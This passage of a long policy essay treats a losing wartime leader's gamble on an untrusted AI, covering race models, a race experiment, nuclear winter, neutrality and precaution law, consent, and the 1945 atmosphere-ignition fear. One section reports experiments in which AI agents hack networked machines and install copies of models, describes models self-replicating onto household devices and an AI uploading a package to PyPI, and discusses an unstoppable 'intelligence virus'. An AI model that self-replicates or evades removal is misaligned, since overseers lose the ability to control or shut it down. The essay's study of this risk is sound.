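In the same numerical example, if news takes two units of time on average, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas make disaster certain only when trust is very low, with each firm seeing less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. The high-trust range begins at about 17%. These percentages depend on the example's numbers and are not estimates for any real rivalry.

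Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can make a firm less willing to stop first, because it loses less by waiting for proof. If both firms wait, neither stops. At some levels of trust, faster detection therefore first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together. Stopping becomes attractive again only once detection is fast enough for a firm to risk going first.

A leader facing ruin may behave the same way without being crazy in this sense, because stopping means defeat. An enemy that understands this has good reason to doubt any promise to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a "nothing left to lose" effect, which appears when the danger persists after both firms have stopped. Firms that already live with a high risk of disaster have less future profit to protect, so a higher background risk makes the race last longer.

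### Progress that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, or pause and start again, instead of taking the drastic step of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that research. Firms can race, or they can keep level with safety research and face no risk.

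In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint. When the risk from racing is low, firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping to a safe pace can be equilibria. When the risk is high, keeping to a safe pace remains an equilibrium but all-out racing does not. This conflicts with Tan's result less than it seems, because Tan varies how bad a catastrophe would be, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is. But likelihood also affects the decision in Tan's model, and the models differ more in what a state or firm can expect from its rival if it holds back.

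At intermediate risk, firms can sustain a safe pace because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to speed up in response. Secrecy weakens that threat. If a firm's new technology stays hidden until it is deployed, a firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. A longer lag before deployment means a bigger lead, and at intermediate risk there can be a maximum lag beyond which the firms can no longer sustain a safe pace. A short lag does not help when the risk is low, and even a long one does no harm when the risk is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

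War makes restraint harder because governments hide their weapons programmes and because a leader who expects to fall within months has little to fear from a rival that will speed up next year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model too, firms that care less about the future are more likely to race. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if the firms also took other people's losses into account.

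### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that people work out their best strategy and follow it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

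Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its choices differed significantly from those of the other two groups, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

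The clearest other pattern in the choices of the 338 participants was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weak, and the paper's title overstates it. The result was just significant at the usual 0.05 level when the analysis included each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not when it left that choice out (p = 0.113). It also applies only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more inclined to choose Unsafe again.

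Even if the pattern is real, fear of falling behind may not explain it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment at no risk. The losing leader's losses are similarly limited.

In the experiment, the risk fell entirely on the player who took it, whereas the leader's gamble endangers everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han chose this design to isolate individual incentives, and they acknowledge that many real safety failures harm other people. Someone who would gamble with their own winnings might refuse to gamble with other people's lives, or might gamble more freely if somebody else would bear the loss. An experiment in which a setback cost bystanders money could help show which reaction is more common.

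## How the danger reaches neutral states and what the law owes them

A neutral state takes no part in the war or the race, but its hospitals, banks and power companies run on much the same software as everyone else's. Weapons aimed at an enemy's computers have already hurt bystanders, even without AI. In June 2017 hackers planted a destructive program, NotPetya, in the updates of an accounting package that many Ukrainian firms used. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The program crippled companies far from the war, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

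### How an AI could cross a border

NotPetya could only use the methods built into it. An AI system could work out new ways into machines as it spread, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a network of vulnerable machines. An agent had to break into a machine and install a working copy of an AI model there, which could then attack the next machine. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that can run on a single data-centre chip, managed this in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 managed it in 81%, though it was copying a Qwen model, not itself. In the previous generation of leading models, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 failed every time.

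Companies keep the files that make up their best models on guarded servers, so a model would have to steal its own files before it could copy itself. A government that installs a model on military computers near the front might make that theft easier.

Smaller models could spread without data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that models small enough to run on these devices can already do many of the steps of copying themselves, but make mistakes when stringing them together. Stronger models complete the whole chain in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small ones to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. The copies would spread slowly, taking days to double, but nobody could stop them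 by switching off a central server. If they doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two.

Researchers have demonstrated break-ins and copying under test conditions, but not that a model could keep spreading across the real internet while defenders tried to remove it. The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI spread on the real internet, but it was a piece of software, not the model itself.

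An AI can also hurt a neutral country without entering it, by damaging something the country depends on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how a limited nuclear exchange could cause this kind of harm. Because food, water, energy, trade and finance are so tightly linked, water and power systems could collapse and food prices could soar far beyond any blast zone. An AI attack on ports, payment systems or satellites might set off a similar chain, but that is an extrapolation, and the evidence so far concerns single targets. In November 2026 a cyberattack hit the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The investigation was still open when the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

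The last step, from an AI that spreads to one that humanity cannot stop, is conjecture. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a hypothetical "intelligence virus" that distributes copies of itself so widely that no one can switch it off. The experiments on copying support part of this scenario. The rest requires an AI that can defeat an organised effort to remove it and whose goals lead it to harm people or take control from them. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Governments therefore cannot count on preventing such an outcome, though that does not make it likely.

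### Nuclear winter

Scientists have studied one danger of this kind for more than 40 years. In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

In 2022 an international team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve. They used six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and matched each to a week-long war. Five of the wars were between India and Pakistan, and the sixth was the United States and its allies against Russia. A climate model calculated how the soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. A second model calculated the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a third calculated the catch of sea fish.

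The team then added up the calories available in each country in the second year after the war, when stored food would have run out. In the main death estimates, they assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 calories a day and that the rest starve. The table gives four of the six cases.

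| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

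India and Pakistan together had about 1.4 billion people in 2010, the year of the team's food data. Even if everyone in both countries starved in the largest modelled war between them, more than a billion of the dead would be from other countries. The true share of bystanders would be much higher, because cooling damages northern farming most. In that war, the food supply falls by 89% in Russia, 82% in China and 79% in the United States, but by only 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan, leaving aside the war's local destruction. Australia does much better, because its wheat grows well in the modelled climate.

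These estimates depend partly on how people would behave. If countries shared food equally, ate all of the livestock feed and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest war between India and Pakistan. The team left out greenhouses and hardier crops, which would save lives, as well as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths. It also omitted damage to the ozone layer. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports newer modelling in which a small war in the tropics harms the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

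The main scientific dispute is about the soot, which the 2022 team took as a starting point. At Congress's request, the US National Academies reviewed the field in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025). The reviewers ran no models of their own. They found large gaps in what scientists know about how commanders would choose targets, how modern cities burn, how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. They noted that the uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosion to the famine. They also thought a country would probably use around half of its arsenal. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the 2022 team's largest.

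Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that studies largely agree that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but disagree about whether fires would lift it that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have doubted them. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable nuclear arsenal has shaped their judgment. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

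Brian Toon, who worked on the 2022 estimate, still thinks deaths from environmental and social collapse could outnumber those from the blasts by ten to one. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of an October 2026 lecture at Stanford University, gives Toon's estimate but warns that deaths from environmental change are difficult to predict.

Nuclear winter therefore shows that a war can endanger more bystanders than combatants, but it is a poor guide to the size of the danger from AI. Climate modellers can check some of their work against volcanic eruptions and smoke from large forest fires, whereas nobody has watched an AI escape human control on a large scale. Soot settles within about a decade, whereas a capable AI might adapt to countermeasures. Australia's latitude would not protect it from software. The danger from AI could also be smaller, because bombing cities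 directly causes fires, while an untrusted AI may turn out to be obedient and harm no outsider.

The two dangers also differ in how they might deter an attacker. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a successful nuclear first strike could destroy the attacker's own country through its effects on the climate, an idea now called "self-assured destruction". An AI catastrophe would destroy the attacker's country too. But that prospect deters only leaders who think they have something left to lose, and a leader facing ruin may not think so.

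### The protection of neutral territory

The main treaty on neutrality in land war is the fifth Hague Convention of 1907. Its first article makes neutral territory inviolable. Belligerents may not move troops or munitions across it, and a neutral state may use force to keep them out without joining the war. In return, the neutral state must treat both sides alike and stop them from using its territory in those ways. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, confirmed in its opinion on nuclear weapons that neutrality applies in every international armed conflict, whatever the weapon.

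The treaty's drafters, who had armies and telegraphs in mind, allowed a neutral state to leave its telegraph and telephone cables open to belligerents, as long as it applies any restrictions to both sides. By analogy, a belligerent probably breaks no rule if its military AI's data merely passes through a neutral country's part of the internet, but it plainly violates neutrality if it sends the AI to attack computers in that country.

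It is harder to classify an AI that a belligerent aims at its enemy but that then spreads by itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, considers spillover from ordinary cyberattacks. It takes the view that unforeseeable effects in a neutral country do not breach neutrality, and that foreseeable ones have to be weighed case by case against the belligerent's military needs. After the incidents of 2026, a leader could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen that an AI might spread.

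Neutrality law has a more basic limit, because it forbids intrusions but barely addresses the risk of one. In the running example, a neutral country of 9 million people faces 900,000 expected deaths from the moment the leader deploys the AI. If the AI never enters the country, the government has no intrusion to complain about.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Another branch of law, which deals with danger more directly, grew out of a dispute about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It required Canada to control the smelter's emissions. But the tribunal insisted on clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody could provide for an extinction that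 has not happened. The American farmers could provide it because their crops had already been damaged.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, went further in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. These cover activities with either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place has to authorise it in advance and assess the risk. It also has to notify the countries likely to suffer and consult them about prevention, so a government that followed these rules could not deploy an untrusted AI in secret.

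However, the articles fit a laboratory accident better than a wartime decision. They concern the physical consequences of activities that international law does not otherwise prohibit. The Commission explained that they cover the risk of a weapons depot exploding by accident, but not the risk of a government deciding to use the weapons in war. An AI that escapes from a military laboratory resembles the exploding depot, while a leader's order to deploy it looks more like the decision to use the weapons. A neutral state could reply that nobody ordered the loss of control that follows. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to its national security, which would cover most of what the neutral state wanted to know. They are not a treaty, and they bind states only where they reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory.

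The International Court of Justice gave the duty much more weight in its climate opinion of July 23, 2025. The judges held unanimously that customary law obliges every state to take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. How much care a state must take depends on how probable and severe the harm is and on what the state can do. The Court set a stringent standard for the climate and held that states may not wait for full scientific certainty before acting. A state that takes too little care commits a wrongful act, and other states can hold it responsible even if they have suffered no special injury, because it owes the duty to all of them.

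A neutral state threatened by an AI would want to use all of these points. But the judges were applying a duty to protect the environment, and they relied on decades of measurements and on UN scientific reports that governments had already accepted. There is no comparable agreement about AI. If a court extended the duty to AI, it would ask what a careful state would have done, and a leader who had deployed a system that nobody could vouch for would struggle to answer. The leader's state would probably plead necessity.

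### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the law already covers AI. They begin with the precautionary principle, which states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They quote an ambassador of Vanuatu, a low-lying Pacific state, who explained in 1991 why his government would not wait for conclusive proof of climate change: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

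Under the right to life, states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, even when the threat comes from a private company or the harm falls abroad. Human rights bodies, unlike most international courts, can already hear complaints about this. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the extinction risk from AI, license and supervise its development, and prosecute those responsible if an AI system kills people. They argue that the lack of scientific agreement about the risk is no excuse, because precaution is meant for that situation.

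They start from the premise that the risk is not zero, but that is true of almost anything, as Häggström's example of crossing a street shows. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set a stricter test, requiring precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Expert warnings and tests in which models copy themselves arguably meet that standard, although they do not give a probability.

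The legal status of precaution is less secure. Druzin and colleagues call it a general principle of international law, but they also cite authorities who disagree. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as such, and the seabed chamber saw only a trend towards recognition. The 2025 climate opinion helps their case because the Court treated precaution as part of due care, but it did so for the environment. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing treaties and court decisions on public health and food safety. These make it reasonable to extend the principle to AI, though no international court has done so.

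The precautionary principle may also permit states to act without obliging them to. The jurist James Crawford thought it could mean only that regulation is justified while a risk remains uncertain. That would let a neutral state regulate its own AI companies, but would do nothing about a foreign leader's system. The neutral state also cannot count on making the foreign government prove that the system is safe. When Argentina complained about a pulp mill on its border with Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that the principle did not shift the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that such a shift lacks enough international support, but still think it logical for AI developers to bear the burden, since they know most about their own products.

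Courts have often required a more definite threat before applying the right to life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. A year earlier, it had rejected a claim by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that renewing its licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues point to newer decisions that look further ahead, among them *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat that rising seas would pose to Pacific islanders in 10 to 15 years. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands.

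People in neutral countries would also have to show that they were within the jurisdiction of the state they were complaining about. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for environmental damage that its activities do to people abroad, and Druzin and colleagues extend this to AI. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024. It rejected complaints by six young people from Portugal about the greenhouse gas emissions of 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. If a farmer in neutral Switzerland complained to the same court about a belligerent's AI, the complaint would probably fail for the same reason.

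War weakens the argument again, because killing that complies with the laws of war does not normally violate the right to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that no aim, including national defence, could justify an AI that brought about human extinction. But the leader in the running example is choosing a 10% chance of extinction, and a court would have to decide whether that chance is itself disproportionate. The leader could also appeal to precaution, since defeat is a serious and irreversible threat too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and failing to act. But he accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. That rule would favour not using the AI, because the country would survive an ordinary defeat, while humanity might not survive the AI.

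This is a fairly good argument that governments should assess and supervise dangerous AI at home in peacetime, but it offers much less support to a neutral state that wants to stop another country's army.

### What a neutral state can do beforehand

Even a state with a good legal case may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its orders. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia continued them. The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the belligerents' consent, as it did on climate change at Vanuatu's initiative. That opinion took more than two years, so states would have to ask for one on AI long before any war.

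In 2001 Ireland, a neutral state, asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal did not halt the plant, but it held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. Neither had to prove that an accident would happen. A similar order on military AI would be valuable, but a treaty would first have to give some tribunal the power to make it.

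Neutral governments can also protect themselves directly. They can make sure power stations and hospitals can run without the internet, and store food in case trade stops. A neutral country that makes AI chips or hosts data centres can refuse to supply either side. These steps would be most useful in what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, where the harm is great but people can still contain it. Against an AI that could defeat every attempt to remove it, they might only delay the harm.

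States without nuclear weapons have acted together to try to change the behaviour of those that have them. Ross explains that the danger of worldwide climate damage was an important reason for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Ireland and New Zealand also led the resolution that created the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, although Britain, France and Russia voted against it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, so it binds only countries that had already given up such weapons or never had them. An AI treaty without the leading AI powers would have the same defect. Existing AI treaties also leave out national defence, the case that matters most here. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not apply to it.

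The most prominent attempt at a wider agreement in 2026 came from Britain. In September, Burnham presented the country as an honest broker that could use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to negotiate a global deal on AI, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 he named it the "Manchester Compact" and set out four aims:

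- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute in testing advanced models, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This may be the most useful part of the plan for a small state with no AI laboratory, which could otherwise learn little about the systems that endanger it. But testers can examine only the models they are given, and a government at war is unlikely to hand over its own.

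Britain has nuclear weapons and is home to Google DeepMind, so it is partly a bystander and partly one of the states whose conduct others want to restrain. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it plans to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law. Under Druzin and colleagues' argument, it would have to seek the agreement and pass the law without waiting.

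The plan has to overcome American reservations, China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Burnham's announcement also does not clearly cover the losing leader. Its first aim, taken literally, would rule out an untrusted AI, but the announcement addresses the companies that develop AI and mentions neither armies nor any penalty for a government that breaks the agreement. Switzerland and Ireland are not members of the G20 in their own right, so they may have little say in whether the final text covers war.

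## Whether anyone has consented to the risk

If a patient agrees to an operation with a 10% chance of death, a surgeon who operates with due care has not wronged the patient, even if the patient dies. Without that agreement, the same operation would be an assault. In the running example, the leader exposes 8 billion people to the same chance of death, and could answer many of their complaints by showing that they had agreed to it.

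### Four kinds of consent

Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), asks what such an agreement could mean for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. The comparison is close, because one country could change the climate for everybody and nobody could opt out. Wong discusses three main kinds of consent and mentions collective consent in a footnote:

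- *Actual consent* is what the patient gives. A competent person who understands the risk and is free to refuse says yes.
- *Tacit consent* is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct, such as staying in a country or accepting a similar risk elsewhere.
- *Hypothetical consent* is the agreement people would give under certain conditions, for instance if they were well informed and reasoning clearly.
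- *Collective consent* is agreement by a group, usually through a vote or representatives, that counts for every member.

Volunteer soldiers come closest to actual consent, since they agreed to follow orders and perhaps to die, but they agreed only to the risks of fighting. Nobody told them about the AI, they may go to prison if they refuse an order to use it, and they cannot accept a risk of death on behalf of their children. Conscripts did not even agree to fight. The leader has not asked the other citizens or anyone in a neutral state, and nobody can ask people who are not yet born.

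David Hume argued in 1748 that people do not consent to a government's authority merely by staying in the country, just as a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by failing to jump into the sea. The same objection applies if a leader claims that citizens tacitly accepted the government's decisions by staying. Emigrating also would not protect them, because the AI endangers every country.

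People's acceptance of other risks doesn't show that they tacitly consent to the leader's gamble. Americans keep driving although about one in 8,000 of them dies on the roads each year, but the gamble is about 800 times as dangerous, and drivers get something in return for the risk. Wong adds that such comparisons need a known probability, which a new technology often lacks, and that they leave the decision to whichever experts measure the risk. Using a chatbot doesn't show tacit consent either, since someone who asks an AI for a recipe hasn't agreed to its use in a war.

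Hypothetical consent is harder to dismiss. If the leader stays in power only by winning, the leader's arithmetic also applies to a citizen of the losing country who counts only their own life. Such a citizen would accept the gamble if life after defeat seemed less than 75% as good as life after victory. A minority that expected the enemy to enslave it might well accept. Most people would have more reason to refuse, since they could expect a tolerable life after an ordinary defeat, and many would also consider the lives of their own and other people's children. The farmer in the neutral country would need to gain about four and a half years of life to break even, which a weapon is unlikely to provide.

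Even if people would have agreed to the risk, they have not done so. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to hypothetical consent in 1975. Wong considers the reply that hypothetical consent gets its force from the values behind the imagined choice. In that case, a leader could appeal to those values directly, and consent would add nothing. People also disagree about the values. Some would rather die than live under occupation, while others would accept almost any government to see their children grow up.

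| Kind of consent | Leader's soldiers | Leader's other citizens | Citizens of a neutral state | People not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Volunteers agreed to fight, but not to this | None | None | Impossible |
| Tacit | Very weak | Very weak | None | Impossible |
| Hypothetical | Plausible if defeat would be terrible | Plausible if defeat would be terrible | Plausible only if they would gain a lot | Unclear, since they may never exist |
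| Collective | Possible through their legislature | Possible through their legislature | Possible only through their own government | They have no representative |

### The veto problem

Medicine can insist on actual consent because an operation usually affects one patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this rule gives one non-expert a veto, even against many expert physicians. Asveld's *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (2006) notes that people have proposed the same rule to make technological risks legitimate.

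A rule requiring everyone's consent amounts to a ban on projects that affect large numbers of people. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that everyone would agree would be about one in 3,000. The rule would almost certainly block a harmless project or a mission to deflect an asteroid, and it would let anyone hold out for a bribe.

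If the rule requires less than unanimity, some people bear the risk against their will. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong name, because such a rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", in a phrase Häggström quotes. Hansson also objects that asking for consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. In the leader's case, people who had to choose between the AI and defeat might want to know why the government had not sought a ceasefire.

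Unanimous consent is too strict a test for dams and airports, because a single objector could block them, but this does not show that the leader may go ahead without it. A government that builds a dam can compensate the villagers who objected, and they may benefit from its next project, whereas extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

### Why Häggström turns to democracy

Häggström's paper on the ethics of releasing AI models opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the driver and the family in the back seat. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas the head of an AI company has asked almost none of the 8 billion people at risk.

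Because of the veto problem, Häggström does not think the companies can ask each person separately, but he argues that they still need the population's collective consent, given democratically. Even if AI kills nobody, he expects it to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, so going ahead without the public's agreement looks like an injustice to everyone. That agreement would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

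This is a reasonable answer to the veto problem, but it is weaker when the risk is extinction. People can accept being outvoted partly because they may win the next election and reverse the decision. Those who lost a referendum on the leader's gamble might never get that chance, which is a reason to require much more than a bare majority. Häggström does not propose a threshold.

### One country voting for the rest

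Suppose the losing country has 50 million people and all of them vote to deploy the AI. They are about 0.6% of the people at risk. Their vote could authorise the risk to themselves, but it is hard to see how it could authorise the risk to anyone else.

Wong discusses the *all-affected principle*, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, it would give foreigners a vote on a country's interest rates, so most governments ignore it in everyday matters. People facing a one-in-ten chance of death have a much stronger claim to a say. Wong cites some writers on geoengineering who would accept a decision by legitimate institutions that represent all the affected people and respect their moral rights. A national legislature represents only its own country's citizens. The UN General Assembly comes closer to representing everyone, but many of the governments that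 vote there did not win a free election.

A neutral country's parliament could consent to the risk on behalf of its citizens, perhaps in return for a share of the AI's benefits, but the leader would first have to tell the parliament about the AI. Even if every parliament in the world consented, nobody would have the authority to consent for future generations.

### Whether secrecy defeats consent at home

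A government at war will want to hide its AI from the enemy, which means hiding it from its own voters too. Voters cannot consent to a risk they have never heard of, but they can agree in advance to a way of making decisions, which some writers on medical research call "broad consent". Most citizens, for example, accept that generals don't publish their plans.

A legislature could use this approach for AI. In peacetime, it could debate and pass a law on when the armed forces may deploy an unverified system, and appoint a closed committee to apply it. This would give citizens a real, if indirect, say without revealing military secrets. A general grant of war powers is much weaker evidence of consent, especially if the legislature passed it before anyone had thought of such a weapon.

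During the Second World War, the United States developed the atomic bomb without public debate. In 1944 a few leaders of Congress learned what the money was for and helped hide it from their colleagues. The Nation (2025) describes a critic's objection that this secrecy was deeply undemocratic because it denied the public any chance to deliberate on an irrevocable decision. The secrecy also hid a fear that the first test of the bomb might destroy the world.

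### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to study how atomic weapons might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fusion would release more heat, which could cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in the oceans might react as well.

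Arthur Compton, who directed the atomic research in Chicago, was on holiday in Michigan when Oppenheimer came by train to tell him of the danger. RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017) quotes Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, in which he concluded that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made". He thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

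Hans Bethe, another of the Berkeley physicists, worked through the problem and found ignition extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Work on the bomb continued. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer thought they had no choice, because German scientists might build one first.

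The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the gains and losses in a secret report dated August 14, 1946. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. At a temperature far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

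The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so further work was "highly desirable". They wrote this 13 months after the test, so it cannot show what anyone had read beforehand, though Häggström presents it as a doubt left open when the test went ahead. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943.

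Physicists have disagreed about how certain anyone could have been in 1945 that the first atomic test would not ignite the air. Bethe told Horgan that this was absolutely clear before the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not call ignition impossible. Teller took a similar view in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air, and that the first atomic test had been riskier because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

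Later research showed that the test never endangered the atmosphere. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the results mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes simulations at the Livermore weapons laboratory of a 375-megaton explosion, far larger than any real one. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". The people who ordered the test had to rely on much weaker evidence.

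### Compton's three in a million

Compton is often said to have set a limit on acceptable risk. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for *The American Weekly* in 1959. In Nautilus's account of Buck's article, Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The risk in the running example is more than 30,000 times as high as three in a million.

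There are good reasons to doubt that Compton set such a limit. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. But Bethe's memory was imperfect, since he mistakenly placed the interview in the late 1940s. A stronger reason is that the surviving calculations don't produce odds. They compare energy gained with energy lost, so anyone who wanted odds would have had to judge separately how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

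The comparison with Nazi rule is better sourced, because it appears in Compton's own memoir. But he published the memoir in 1956, when he knew that Germany had lost and the air had not caught fire, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done in 1942 if the calculations had come out differently.

### Who knew and who decided

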